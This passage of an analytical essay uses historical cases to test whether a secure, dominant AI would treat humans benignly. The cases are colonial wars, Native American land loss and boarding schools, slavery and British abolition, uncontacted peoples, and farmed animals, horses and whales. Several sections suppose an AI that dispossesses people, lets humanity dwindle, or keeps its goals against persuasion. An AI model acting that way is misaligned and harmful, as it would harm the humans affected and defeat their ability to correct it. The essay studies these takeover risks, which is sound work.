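Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, comes closest to testing fear and gain in the same study. Using data on wars between states from 1816 to 2003, he found that governments were more likely to target civilians when they planned to annex territory, or when they were desperate because a war was going badly or killing too many of their soldiers. His example of desperation is Britain's attempt to starve Germany into surrender in the First World War.

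Downes argues that fear is part of why states attack civilians when annexing land, even though the motive seems to be gain. The people living there can threaten the invading army and might rebel later. In his later book, *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), he likewise argues that an aggressor sees the people living on land it wants as a threat and may attack them to remove them.

The invader fears rebellion only because it wants the land. Suppose a territory is worth 10 to an invader. Later rebellions would reduce that by 6 if the inhabitants stayed, and driving them out would reduce it by 3. The invader would gain 4 by keeping them and 7 by expelling them, so it expels them. An invader with no fear of rebellion could keep them and gain 10. In this example, security would protect the inhabitants from expulsion, but it would also make the conquest more attractive. An invader that wanted empty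 land for its own settlers would expel them even if it were secure.

*Victims of War*, a review of Downes's book in the Wilson Quarterly, objects that nobody knows even to the nearest million how many civilians died in the First World War, and that Downes treats "civilian" and "noncombatant" as synonyms. The bigger limitation for the question about AI is that his data cover wars between states, which could usually retaliate.

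### Colonial wars

Colonial powers were usually much stronger than the people they fought. In 193 cases of states fighting colonial wars between 1816 and 2003, MacDonald found that the states targeted civilians 76 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for wars between states. Downes had put the colonial figure at 29 percent, based on 84 cases. MacDonald suspects the difference comes from his larger sample and from recent research into abuses that earlier historians had missed.

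He then compared colonial wars with one another, controlling for factors such as each war's length and the colonial power's aims, and found four conditions that made attacks on civilians more likely.

| Condition | Rise in the predicted chance of targeting civilians | Odds multiplied by | Term in the inequality it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colony had many settlers | 61 percentage points | 19 | *G*: settlers wanted land, cattle and labour |
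| The enemy belonged to a different perceived race | 46 points | 7 | *C*: the attackers cared less about the victims |
| The colony relied on local rulers and their fighters | 34 points | 5 | *G* and *F*: these allies looted, and the colonial state was weak |
| The enemy fought as guerrillas | 18 points | 8 | *F*: civilians could help the guerrillas |

The third column follows from MacDonald's coefficients, and the last column is an interpretation. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Guerrilla tactics raise the odds of attacks on civilians about as much as a racial difference does, though their effect is the smallest in percentage points. That effect is smaller because MacDonald set the other conditions at their most common values, which already made attacks likely.

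The large effect of settlers is the best statistical evidence here for the gain motive. In Queensland, white farmers poisoned Aboriginal people's crops and kidnapped women and children to clear land for grazing. Raiding parties stole an estimated 100,000 cattle during the Matabele War of 1893. But settlers also tended to be more racist than colonial officials and more frightened of losing their position, so the 61 points don't measure greed alone. MacDonald also used a low threshold, counting a colony as having many settlers if they made up more than 0.5 percent of its population.

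MacDonald's results also give the claim some support. Attacks on civilians were less common in colonies that a power ruled directly, through its own officials and police. He suggests that good intelligence and well-controlled forces let these governments deal with trouble early and restrain their own soldiers. During a revolt in southern India in 1921, for example, the government declared martial law but forbade troops to persecute the inhabitants. Firm control may reduce killing, though his data don't show how much these governments took in taxes, land or labour.

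Colonial powers were also less secure than their weapons suggest. A few officials often governed a huge population and knew very little about what its people were planning. MacDonald thinks this weakness led to paranoia and displays of violence meant to frighten people into obedience. Some of the violence might have stopped if the rulers had felt safer, but his figures can't show how much.

### Treaties and battles in North America

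A ruler's restraint, in the economic models in the previous section, depends on how much it would lose by taking. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) applied similar reasoning to land disputes between white settlers and Native Americans. Fighting brings losses to both sides, so both should prefer to bargain unless one of them expects to lose little by fighting or finds bargaining difficult.

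Suppose some land is worth 100 to each side, and the settlers have a 50 percent chance of winning a war for it. The war would cost the settlers 20 and the tribe 10. The settlers expect to gain 30 from fighting, so they will pay up to 70 for the land. The tribe expects to gain 40 from fighting and will accept any price above that. Now suppose better weapons raise the settlers' chance of winning to 90 percent and lower their cost to 5. They expect to gain 85 from fighting and will pay at most 15, while the tribe expects to gain nothing and will accept any price. Peace is still possible, but the tribe gets far less for its land.

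If negotiating also costs the settlers 20, perhaps because it's unclear who has the right to sell, they will still pay up to 50 in the first case, so a treaty is still possible. In the second case they fight, because even free land would leave them with 80 after negotiating, compared with 85 from fighting.

The historical record roughly fits this pattern. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a summary of the research, reports that treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, after which warfare became the main way to settle disputes. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the change around 1840. Before then, settlers generally had to do their own fighting or call on a local militia, which gave them a reason to prefer a peaceful deal. The standing army created during the Mexican War of the 1840s shifted much of the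 burden of fighting onto other people. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties.

Many other things changed over the same period, including the number of settlers and where they were moving, so a correlation over a few decades in one country can't prove that military advantage was the cause. The count also treats every treaty as peaceful, although some tribes signed because they expected to lose a war. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested this with the terms of the treaties and concluded that the government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid for Indian land.

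This counts against the claim. The Native Americans' ability to fight back had protected them, and losing it made them less of a threat without making the settlers want their land less. In the inequality, *F* and *R* fell together while *G* stayed high. A later fall in the number of battles would not show that the Native Americans were safer, since it could mean that they could no longer fight.

### Whether power itself kills

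The political scientist Rudolph Rummel thought concentrated power was the main cause of mass killing. He used the word *democide* for the intentional killing of unarmed people by governments, including genocide, massacres, deaths in labour camps and some famines. In *Democracy, Power, Genocide, and Mass Murder* (1995), he estimated that states and similar groups had killed nearly 170 million people this way between 1900 and 1987. He found that the best predictor was how totalitarian a regime was, followed by how often it was involved in war or rebellion. Ethnic diversity, economic development and education did not account for the killing.

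Rummel's death counts are unreliable. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, checked Rummel's figures for communist Yugoslavia and found that they relied largely on hearsay and biased authors, and were much too high compared with demographic research. Rummel had assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out, which is unlikely when the highest estimates are far above the others. Rummel published a defence, but Dulić objected in *A Reply to Rummel* that it avoided his main criticism, about the quality of the sources.

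Barbara Harff, who studies the causes of genocide, also thinks that Rummel nearly always favored the highest guesses. In *The Comparative Analysis of Mass Atrocities and Genocide* (2017), she adds that democide is too broad a category to explain well because it combines killings with very different motives. She gives counterexamples in both directions. Saudi Arabia is one of the most authoritarian states, but its executions number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy when its government killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people while suppressing a rebellion in 1989 and 1990.

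Harff concludes that a regime's power is "a permissive condition, not a root cause". In her statistical work, state collapse was three and a half times more likely to lead to genocide or political mass murder under an autocracy than under a democracy, when other risk factors were present. This fits the inequality well because a crisis gives rulers something to fear (a high *F*) and autocracy means few people can stop them (a low *R*).

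Rummel's scale also measures dominance more than security. A dictator can have almost unlimited power over each of his subjects and still be terrified of all of them, partly because nobody dares to tell him what they think. If the most powerful rulers are often among the most frightened, the link between power and killing could come from their fear, and Rummel's figures can't rule this out.

Fear does not fully explain mass killing either. According to Harff, the largest death tolls, in the Soviet Union, China, Nazi Germany and Cambodia, came from attempts to remake society to fit an ideology. Similarly, in Valentino's wider theory, as Kalyvas (2016) describes it, leaders use mass killing both to counter threats and to achieve their most important ideological goals. A ruler with such an ideology may kill people who own nothing he wants, because he wants a society without them. The nearest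 equivalent would be an AI whose final goal required a world with different people or no people. Greater security would only give such an AI more freedom to pursue that goal.

### Who is missing from the data

A country with no protests and no killings might have a government that leaves people alone, or one that has frightened them into silence. Zhukov (2023) argues that governments that defeat their challengers through repression will probably keep using it, because dismantling the police state could let a new challenger emerge. The killing may fall while people become less free. Someone who counted only deaths would conclude that the government had become benign as it became secure, although it had reached only the lowest grade (not killing) and not the next (leaving people alone).

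Once a conqueror has destroyed or expelled a people, that people no longer appears in the data. Suppose a conqueror wants the land of twenty peoples. Ten fight back, and the conqueror kills some of their civilians every year for ten years. The other ten are too weak to fight, and the conqueror drives them out in the first year. A researcher who records each people once a year will find 110 cases of violence, 100 of them against peoples who were resisting. About 91 percent of the violence will look like a response to a threat, although half the peoples lost their land without threatening anyone.

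A list of wars would leave out the ten weaker peoples. MacDonald, for example, included only conflicts with at least a thousand deaths from sustained combat, so his data leave out peoples who were too weak to fight and peoples whom a colonial power treated well enough that no war broke out. The 76 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often the strong harm the weak in general.

The studies of killing in war also mostly leave out by-product harm, because they count civilians whom a state targeted on purpose. If a government ruined a people's water supply while building a mine and thousands died, there would be no battle or massacre to record. Rummel's definition covers some deaths from neglect, but even he left the victims of China's 1959–1961 famine out of his original total. He added them only after deciding that the government had caused the famine intentionally.

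## How subordinated peoples fared once resistance had ended

Humans under a secure AI would be in a position similar to that of defeated peoples who had stopped fighting. The later treatment of those peoples therefore tests the claim that security makes the strong benign more directly than lists of wars and massacres, which mostly leave them out. A case counts only if the stronger side was already secure. If it still harmed the weaker side, fear can't be the main reason.

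No human case fits the rule perfectly. The United States after its Indian wars and modern states with isolated tribes in their forests fit it well. The Australian frontier and Atlantic slavery fit only partly, because settlers on remote sheep stations feared attacks and slave owners feared revolts, even when the British Empire behind them was in no danger. Historians also know more about peoples who survived than about those who didn't, which probably makes the strong look kinder than they were.

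### Native American land after the wars

By the late 1880s the fighting was almost over, and no tribe could endanger the United States. But settlers wanted more land, and the tribes still held about 138 million acres, around 7 percent of the land in the lower 48 states. Congress transferred much of it out of tribal ownership without a war.

The Dawes Act of 1887 allowed the president to divide up any reservation with good farmland or pasture. According to the National Archives' *Dawes Act (1887)*, the head of each family received 160 acres, single adults and orphans 80 each, and other children 40 each. The government held these plots in trust for 25 years, during which the owners could not sell them. It could also buy the leftover land if the tribe agreed, and had to reserve any farmland it bought for settlers. Suppose 250 families, each a couple with two young children, lived on a reservation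 of 200,000 acres. They would receive 240 acres per family, or 60,000 acres in all, leaving 140,000 acres for sale.

The FEMA web page *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* reports that tribal land in the US fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934, a loss of about 65 percent. Families lost many of their own plots as well as the "surplus" land left over after allotment. They could not easily borrow money to farm land that the government held in trust, and inheritance split the plots into pieces too small to be useful. Many families sold their plots once the trust ended.

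Miller, Shane and Snipp (2024), in *The Impact of United States Assimilation and Allotment Policy*, tested whether the policy also increased mortality. The 1910 census recorded how many children Native American women had borne, how many were still alive, and when each woman's household had received its land. A woman who received land at 20 had spent more of her life under the policy than a woman of the same age who received it at 35. Miller and colleagues used such differences within tribes to estimate that allotment raised the share of children who died by a little more than 15 percent. A secondary analysis, which needed more assumptions, suggested that mortality among young Native Americans rose by nearly a third.

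Hacker and Haines (2006), in *American Indian Mortality in the Late Nineteenth Century*, also found higher child mortality where families had received plots. But they found lower child mortality among English speakers, and estimated that the two effects together lowered mortality by about 4 percent. The evidence that the land policy killed children is therefore stronger than the evidence that assimilation as a whole did. Probably few people wanted these deaths, which were mostly a by-product of taking the land.

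Many supporters of the Dawes Act hoped that private ownership would protect Native Americans from losing more land, while others wanted to speed up the loss, according to Perlego's *Dawes Act*, a book extract. Critics on the House Committee on Indian Affairs thought the real aim was to give the land to white settlers. In a passage quoted in Stanford University's *Research links 19th-century land program to sharp rise in Native American mortality* (2025), they wrote that doing this "in the name of Humanity" was worse than doing it out of greed.

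This case is strong evidence against the claim, because the taking continued on a huge scale when there was almost nothing left to fear. It also counts against Tipler's argument that AIs would leave people alone because they had plenty of room elsewhere, since the United States had plenty of room too. But the land went to individual settlers, who wanted it because 160 acres could provide a living. A single AI might compare the Earth with everything else it owned, and the Earth would be a far smaller share of that than 7 percent.

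### Schools that were supposed to help

The government also tried to change the people themselves. The Department of the Interior's *Secretary Haaland Announces Major Milestones for Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative* (2024) reports that an investigation identified 417 federal boarding schools for Native American children and confirmed that at least 973 children died while attending them. The investigation also estimated that the government made more than $23.3 billion (in 2023 dollars) available for these schools and related policies between 1871 and 1969.

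Bryan Newland, the official who led the investigation, said that federal policies were meant to obtain tribal territory as well as destroy tribal cultures. Nebraska Studies' *Indian Land under the Dawes Act of 1887* reports that the government used money from "surplus" land to set up schools. But the desire for land alone hardly explains why the government ran schools for a century. The official reasoning was that people who had adopted white customs would no longer need the government to look after them.

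Children also lost their families through adoption and foster care. According to *Because its power remains naturalized*, a paper on colonialism and health, the public learned in the 1970s that up to a third of Indigenous children had been separated from their parents. Soares and Yudkowsky worry about an AI that cares about people but wants to alter them. The boarding schools are a human example, and greater security would not have ended them, since a government at peace had, if anything, more money and attention to give the schools.

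### The Australian pastoral frontier

No Aboriginal group could have driven the British out of Australia, though a few people with spears could kill a shepherd or scatter a flock. The settlers wanted grazing land. Hunter-gatherers need a large area to feed each person, and sheep and cattle use the grass and water that wild game depends on. A sheep farmer could therefore ruin his neighbours' food supply without meaning them any harm. If they then killed his sheep to eat, he had a reason to see them as a threat.

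Fear caused some of the frontier violence, but much of that fear existed only because the settlers had taken the land. The crop poisonings and kidnappings that MacDonald describes in Queensland were meant to clear the land.

The historian Patrick Wolfe generalised from cases like this in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006). He argued that settler colonies always tend to eliminate the native population, but not always by killing it. Settlers can also drive people away, confine them to reserves or absorb them into white society. Wolfe thought the settlers' primary motive was access to territory, though they may talk about race, religion or civilisation. He cited the anthropologist Deborah Bird Rose's remark that native people get in the way of settlers just by staying at home.

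According to an essay from E-International Relations, the dispossession of Aboriginal Australians began before settlers arrived. Europeans denied that "uncivilised" peoples could be sovereign, so they did not recognise Aboriginal people as the legal owners of their land.

Wolfe's theory is hard to refute because he counts so many policies as elimination, including expelling people, educating their children and marrying them into the settler population. Critics also note that settler colonies exploited native workers, and sometimes moved between exploiting people and eliminating them. We would expect this if settlers compared the value of the people's work with the value of the land without the people living there, as the AI does in the clearing model. For humans under an AI, Rose's remark is the most worrying part of the theory, because people could be harmless and obedient and still occupy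 something the AI wanted.

### When the strong want the people themselves

Slave owners wanted people for their labour, so they had an interest in keeping them alive and able to work. Thompson expected a patient owner to treat them well if doing so raised output. Whether good treatment is profitable depends on how easily the owner can replace a worker.

An owner can profit from working someone to death even when that person is valuable to him. In an invented example that ignores discounting, an owner who works someone brutally makes 20 a year from him for 7 years, until he dies, while an owner who treats him better makes 15 a year for 15 years. If a replacement costs 50, the brutal owner earns about 12.9 a year after paying for the worker, (140 − 50)/7, and the other owner earns about 11.7, (225 − 50)/15. If a replacement costs 100, the brutal owner earns only 5.7 a year and the other earns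 8.3.

When Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, planters in its colonies could no longer import enslaved Africans to replace workers, and abolitionists hoped that treatment would improve. It did not improve, according to *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape. Either the price of replacements did not rise enough to make better treatment pay, or planters had other reasons for brutality. For example, they may have used terror because they feared that workers would otherwise escape or revolt. An AI with nothing to fear from its workers would not need terror, so slavery is weaker evidence than the loss of Native American land against the claim that a secure and dominant AI would become benign.

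Owners valued enslaved people as stores of wealth and as collateral for loans, as well as for their work. In *Capital and Coercion*, Martins (2026) studied households that kept slaves after the ban on the trade. Among small and middling households, he found a pattern that fitted financial motives better than farm profits. Financial motives gave owners a reason to keep enslaved people alive, but not necessarily to care about their happiness.

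### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain's campaign against slavery is the best historical evidence that a secure and dominant power becomes benign toward weaker people. After ending its own slave trade, Britain spent sixty years trying to end other countries' slave trades, and in 1833 Parliament voted to free the slaves in its colonies. The people Britain helped could not threaten it and had little to offer in return.

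Security seems to have helped British abolition at the start. Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, explains that fear of French radicalism and a huge slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, halted reform in Britain for some years, though many of those who were afraid already thought reform was right. The naval victory at Trafalgar in 1805 then removed the threat of invasion, and Parliament banned the slave trade two years later.

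The campaign made Britain less secure. Kaufmann and Pape describe war scares with the United States and Spain, a short war with Brazil, and a quarrel with France over searching ships that helped lose Britain an ally. About 5,000 British people died, mostly of disease. Britain still continued the campaign, even during the Crimean War.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate the economic cost at about 1.8 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Naval, legal and diplomatic work accounts for only 0.05 percentage points of this, and compensation to slave owners for 0.09. Most of the rest is trade that Britain gave up. The estimate is rough. The losses they list add up to 1.95 percent, and they match the total only without lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the lost slave trade.

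Even a much lower figure would be impressive. Sparing humanity might take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and 1.8 percent is 18 million times a billionth. Anyone who doubts that the strong would ever pay to help the weak has to explain this case. But Kaufmann and Pape chose it because it was the most expensive moral effort by any state in modern history, and they found only one clear example of its kind. By comparison, untied development aid from rich countries averaged 0.23 percent of national product between 1975 and 1996.

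Most Britons had long thought slavery wrong, but almost nobody campaigned against it before the 1780s. Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with a historian of abolition, describes people who were horrified by the slave trade and then did nothing. One explanation for the campaign that followed is religious fear. Its core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the established Church, who saw slavery as one of several connected evils in English society and believed that God would punish England if it did not reform. This explanation is less comforting, because people who expect punishment from God do not think of themselves as secure.

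Dissenters were also few. The three largest groups made up about 3.5 percent of adults in 1807 and 6 percent by the mid-1830s. They got their way because the main parties were closely matched and needed their support. In 1832, for example, Dissenters cast the decisive votes for the Whigs and so could demand the end of slavery in the colonies. Kaufmann and Pape think Britain would almost certainly not have paid so much if the parties had been less evenly matched.

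The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan studied votes in Parliament on ending the naval patrols against the slave trade. They similarly found that ideology was the main reason members supported the patrols, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). At their peak, the patrols used over 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet. They freed about 150,000 people but reduced the trade only modestly. The largest fall came after Brazil banned slave imports in 1850, partly under British pressure.

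*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* criticises the myths about the British abolitionist campaign and argues that liberals should use force sparingly. Kaufmann and Pape themselves call the abolitionists' programme closer to cultural imperialism than to respect for other people's wishes. The slaves were far better off free, but British reformers also wanted to decide how they should live.

### Whether slavery had stopped paying

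Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the West Indian sugar colonies were in decline and that abolition suited British capitalism. If he was right, *G* in the inequality had already fallen, so Britain gave up little by ending slavery, and abolition is much weaker evidence of benevolence.

Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, argued the opposite. He thought British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807 and that public protest forced Parliament to act against the country's economic interests. The sugar figures in Kaufmann and Pape support him. British colonies produced 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805, and their share was rising. In the 35 years after the 1807 ban on the slave trade, their output fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled.

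A few historians still argue that slavery was in decline, but most now reject the idea. *Slavery and British Industrialisation* describes a recent revival of support for Williams, mainly for his separate argument that slavery helped Britain industrialise. If that argument is right, slavery was even more valuable than Drescher's critics allowed, at least while Britain was building its first factories.

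Drescher's view suggests that a dominant group can sometimes give up something valuable for moral reasons. But the slave owners, who gave up the most, did not choose to. Other Britons outvoted them and then paid them £20 million in compensation, while the slaves received nothing. A dominant AI would be in a different position from the slave owners, because nobody could outvote it.

### Native American self-government

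The United States later reversed some of its policy towards Native Americans. In 1934 Congress ended allotment and allowed tribes to set up governments with limited powers. John Collier, the federal commissioner of Indian affairs, had lobbied for the law. In his report for that year, reprinted in Salem Press' *A New Deal for American Indians*, he wrote that the loss of land had ruined many Native Americans economically and that the whole policy had broken their spirit.

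By then, much of the best land was gone. *Indians in America*, a 1934 newspaper article, reported that 20 million of the remaining 47 million acres were desert or semi-desert. This made it easier to stop taking land, but it can't be the whole explanation, because businesses in the 1920s still wanted the oil and minerals under the reservations, and some businesses opposed Collier's reforms.

The improvement did not last. After Collier left office in 1945, new officials tried again to force Native Americans to assimilate, under a policy known as "termination". Self-determination, or letting tribes run their own affairs, became a federal priority only in the late 1960s and early 1970s, with the rise of the Red Power protest movement.

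The federal government had been safe from the tribes for about eighty years by then, so its security can't explain why policy changed when it did. Policy got better, worse and better again while the military balance stayed the same. Native Americans have since recovered in number. *Telling our history*, a study of Indigenous elders, reports that there are 9.7 million American Indians and Alaska Natives today, and that they still die younger than white Americans.

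### Peoples whom states leave alone

Some very weak peoples live almost undisturbed. The Sentinelese, on North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, reject all contact, and India forbids outsiders to approach them. Latin America Bureau's *Profit-seeking threatens to wipe out the world's last uncontacted tribes* recounts that in 2018 they killed an American missionary who kept trying to reach them. India did not punish them, which is close to the mercy Nietzsche imagined. Since the late 1980s, Brazil has also had a policy of protecting isolated peoples' land without contacting them.

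Under these policies, both states give up at least the chance to use the land, and neither fears the people it protects. The policies are therefore good evidence that a dominant party can reach the second grade of benign behaviour and leave the weak alone. It is harder to tell whether it still does so when the land is worth a lot.

India's government protects the Sentinelese, but it plans an industrial port and other large projects on Great Nicobar, an island near a major shipping route. Most of the Shompen people who live there are uncontacted. According to Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), the projects could wipe them out. The Shompen are no more dangerous to India than the Sentinelese are, but India wants to develop their island. Two islands can't prove a general rule, but this is the pattern one would expect if gain were the decisive motive.

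Survival International counts at least 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. It lists the following threats to them.

| Threat | Share of the 196 groups affected | Main type of motive |
|---|---|---|
| All resource extraction and similar business activity | 96% | Gain |
| Logging | Nearly 65% | Gain |
| Mining | More than 40% | Gain |
| Drug gangs, all in the Amazon | More than 30% | Gain |
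| Agribusiness | More than 20% | Gain |
| Government-backed infrastructure | At least 38 groups, or 19% | Gain |
| Missionaries | More than one in six | Unwanted help |

The last column is an interpretation. None of these threats comes mainly from fear of the threatened people. Disease makes them all worse, and typically kills more than 80 percent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon. A logger or missionary who brings influenza into a village may kill most of its inhabitants without wanting to hurt anyone.

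Survival International warns that nearly half of uncontacted Indigenous peoples could disappear within ten years, a forecast that assumes present activities continue. The organization has campaigned for Indigenous peoples since 1969, so it has an interest in stressing the danger. Peoples who avoid outsiders are also hard to count, and they can face a threat without suffering much harm from it. The Associated Press' *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (2025) described the count as one of the broadest yet attempted, but this does not confirm the forecast.

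Much of the damage in Brazil also comes from people breaking the law. The state is strong enough to defeat any isolated tribe, but it doesn't fully control its own miners and ranchers. A single AI might control its machines much better than Brazil controls its citizens, in which case its decision to leave people alone would protect them more reliably. If there were many AIs, people would be safe only if all of them kept to that decision or those that did could enforce it on the rest.

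### What produced the improvements

Each improvement had several possible causes, and no case separates them cleanly.

| Improvement | Greater security | Lost economic value | Protest or resistance by the weaker side | Moral argument within the stronger side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain bans its slave trade, 1807 | Helped: the threat of invasion had passed | Probably not | Mixed: the revolt in Saint-Domingue freed people there but delayed reform in Britain | Decisive, with luck in party politics |
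| The US ends allotment, 1934 | No recent change | Partly: much of the best land had gone | Unclear | Important: Collier and other reformers |
| The US turns to self-determination, around 1970 | No recent change | Unclear | Important: Red Power | Probably helped |
| States leave isolated peoples alone | No recent change | Helped on North Sentinel, but much less in the Amazon | Helped: the peoples avoid or attack intruders, and Indigenous neighbours campaign for them | Important |

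Security therefore seems more likely to make kindness easier than to cause it. It helped somewhat in 1807, when fear had been holding back people who already wanted reform. Decades of safety did little for subordinated peoples where the dominant group did not want reform, or wanted land more.

A dominant AI of this kind would be secure by definition, but the other causes of better treatment might be absent. The least reliable of these is a fall in the economic value of what weaker people hold. Poor soil protected some Native American land, and remoteness helps to protect North Sentinel, but better technology makes once worthless things useful. An AI that could build with almost any kind of matter would find few places worthless.

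Red Power activists could pressure officials who answered to voters and courts, but a dominant AI would answer to neither. Saint-Domingue's slaves won their freedom by fighting, which people could not do against such an AI. Protest might still inform an AI that cared about human wishes and had misunderstood them, but it could not force an indifferent one to act on them.

Moral argument is the most hopeful cause of better treatment, because it doesn't depend on the strength of the weaker side. People have even passed laws to protect animals, which can't argue for themselves. But moral argument works only if the stronger side already holds values it can appeal to. The Dissenters could appeal to a religion and an idea of liberty that other Britons shared. An AI would respond to such appeals only if its training had given it suitable values.

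The Dissenters also won as a small minority among people who disagreed. A group of AIs with different goals might contain a similar minority, and so might a single AI with many competing motives, but an AI with one fixed goal would not. It would also have no new generation to replace the old one and change its opinions, as happened over the eighty years between the last Indian wars and self-determination. If Bostrom is right that most AIs would want to keep their present goals, a secure AI would be especially able to keep them, and people might never get a second chance to persuade it.

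## How humans treat animals that cannot threaten them

Animals can't argue, bargain or organise, and apart from the insects that spread disease, hardly any could now do serious damage to a human society. Human dominance over most species is therefore more secure than any empire's dominance over its subjects. Hume remarked that people already had the same relationship with animals that they would have with the weak, rational species he had imagined.

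What happens to a species depends much more on what people want from it than on how much they fear it. They may want its meat, its labour or its land, or they may want it gone. Chickens are far less dangerous to people than tigers, for example, but people still harm them for their meat.

### Animals that people eat

Slaughterhouses killed 83 billion land animals in 2022, about ten for every person alive, according to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*. The number has risen continuously for 60 years. The count excludes the male chicks that egg producers kill because they will never lay. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* puts the 2023 figure at over 85.4 billion, up 1.79 percent in a year, which is about twice the growth rate of the human population. Most of the animals are chickens, with 73 billion killed in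 2021, compared with 1.4 billion pigs and nearly 322 million cattle, according to the trade news site Green Queen.

Green Queen also reports an estimate that 74 percent of farmed land animals live on factory farms, or 94 percent of all farmed animals if fish are included. A meat chicken on such a farm typically lives for about six weeks in a crowded shed. Nobody is afraid of the chicken, and *F* and *R* are both zero in the inequality. *G* is at most a few dollars a bird, but the inequality still holds because *C*, which includes any sympathy the farmer and the customers feel, is even smaller.

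Chicken farmers have the same incentive as Thompson's patient AI, and they provide food, warmth and protection from foxes. But they also get more meat per dollar by crowding the birds and breeding them to grow unnaturally fast. An owner's self-interest protects an animal only where keeping it comfortable also makes it more productive. Farmers' self-interest has, however, greatly increased the number of chickens. Poultry now make up between 56 and 86 percent of the weight of all birds, depending on the estimate used for wild birds.

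People have generally killed more animals for food as they have grown richer. The average Ethiopian eats less than 10 kilograms of meat a year, and the average American more than 100. In China, consumption rose from under 5 kilograms a person in the early 1960s to over 60. Meat consumption has levelled off or fallen slightly in some of the richest countries, such as Germany, but people there have also moved from beef to chicken, which kills more animals because a cow yields more than a hundred times as much meat as a chicken. Someone who replaces 25 kilograms of beef a year with chicken eats about twelve birds instead of about a tenth of a cow.

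### Horses after the tractor

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell 88 percent, from 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960, according to figures in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007). The animals had not become dangerous or worse at their jobs. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) explains that farmers could get more done with a tractor and spend less. On some jobs, a tractor cut operating expenses per acre by up to half compared with a mule.

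Horses also needed land. *Reshaping the Landscape* estimates that draft animals ate the output of about 27 percent of American cropland between 1880 and 1920. The area that fed them peaked at about 93 million acres in 1915. Once tractors were good enough, farmers could grow more valuable crops on that land. The same switch happens in the extension to Thompson's model, where better machines make the site worth more without the workers.

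Farmers could phase out horses by letting them grow old and not breeding more, but many horses died early. Csorba's yearly figures add up to about 3.4 million horses and mules slaughtered for animal food between 1940 and 1958, mostly for dogs and cats, while the number on farms fell by 11.4 million. Other farmers kept their animals longer. In 1956, about 15 percent of the horses and mules on farms did no work or only carried riders. An AI that replaced human workers could likewise let humanity dwindle without killing anyone, by leaving too little land or food for people to raise children.

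The horses that remain have mostly done well. The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact of the Horse Industry in the USA* counts 6.65 million, more than twice the 1960 figure, though the two counts used different methods. Americans now keep horses mainly for sport, recreation and therapy, and spend heavily on them. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) reports that members of horse associations in the state spent about $19,000 on each recreational horse in 2022, and other owners about $3,000.

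Kilby reports that most of these horses have plenty of food, some company and regular treatment for parasites, though a few stand tethered among junk or shut up in dark barns. Owners decide where a horse goes, whether it breeds and when it dies. In a 1998 survey, they had castrated about 85 percent of adult males. On the three grades of benign behaviour, people actively help these horses but do not leave them alone. Minsky thought humans would be lucky to get roughly this future.

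The treatment of wild horses in the United States is a test of whether people are kind to animals that are of no use to them. Until the 1960s, Americans could take wild horses for pet food or kill them to save grass for cattle. A 1971 law protected them, and the government began removing surplus horses from public land and offering them for adoption. By 2005 it was spending $20.1 million a year, about 1/120,000 of federal spending, on keeping animals in holding facilities, or roughly $750 each. In December 2004, Congress changed the law to let the government sell unwanted horses without restrictions, so that it would not have to keep them for life. The United States had paid for these animals for three decades, which is more than we would expect if people were indifferent to them, but even this small cost was enough to make legislators look for a way to avoid it.

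Sympathy for horses has since grown. The Center for Humane Economy's *USDA Halts Trafficking of Horses for Slaughter to Mexico* reports that the number of American horses slaughtered each year fell from nearly 400,000 in 1990 to about 25,000. The group campaigns against the trade and credits campaigning for much of the fall. But the trade's latest setback came in 2026, when the government suspended live exports to Mexico because it feared that a flesh-eating parasite would spread among cattle.

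### Whales and cheap oil

Tipler and Schmidhuber expect an AI to leave the Earth alone because it could get what it wanted elsewhere. Whalers killed far more whales in the century after 1861 than ever before, even though kerosene was already replacing whale oil in lamps. *Vanity Fair* had printed a cartoon that year of whales holding a ball to celebrate the discovery of oil in Pennsylvania. *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that whalers took nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999. About 760,000 of these were sperm whales, compared with roughly 300,000 sperm whales taken in the previous two centuries.

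The sociologist Richard York explained this in a 2017 essay, *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales*, which the environmental website Resilience describes at length. Ships that ran on coal and later diesel could catch blue and fin whales, which had been too fast for sailing crews. Factory ships processed the catch at sea and froze the meat. Meanwhile, manufacturers found new uses for whale oil, such as soap, margarine and nitroglycerine, and by the mid-1930s it made up 37 percent of British margarine. York's general point is that producers use new technology to make more money, not to conserve the old resource.

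In the inequality, kerosene lowered *G* but engines lowered *C*. Suppose the oil from a whale sells for 100 and catching the whale costs 80. If kerosene brings the price down to 60, whalers stop hunting. If engines then cut the cost of a catch to 20, they start again, even though nobody needs whale oil for lamps any more. Similarly, energy from space might make the Earth's resources less important to an AI but much easier for it to take.

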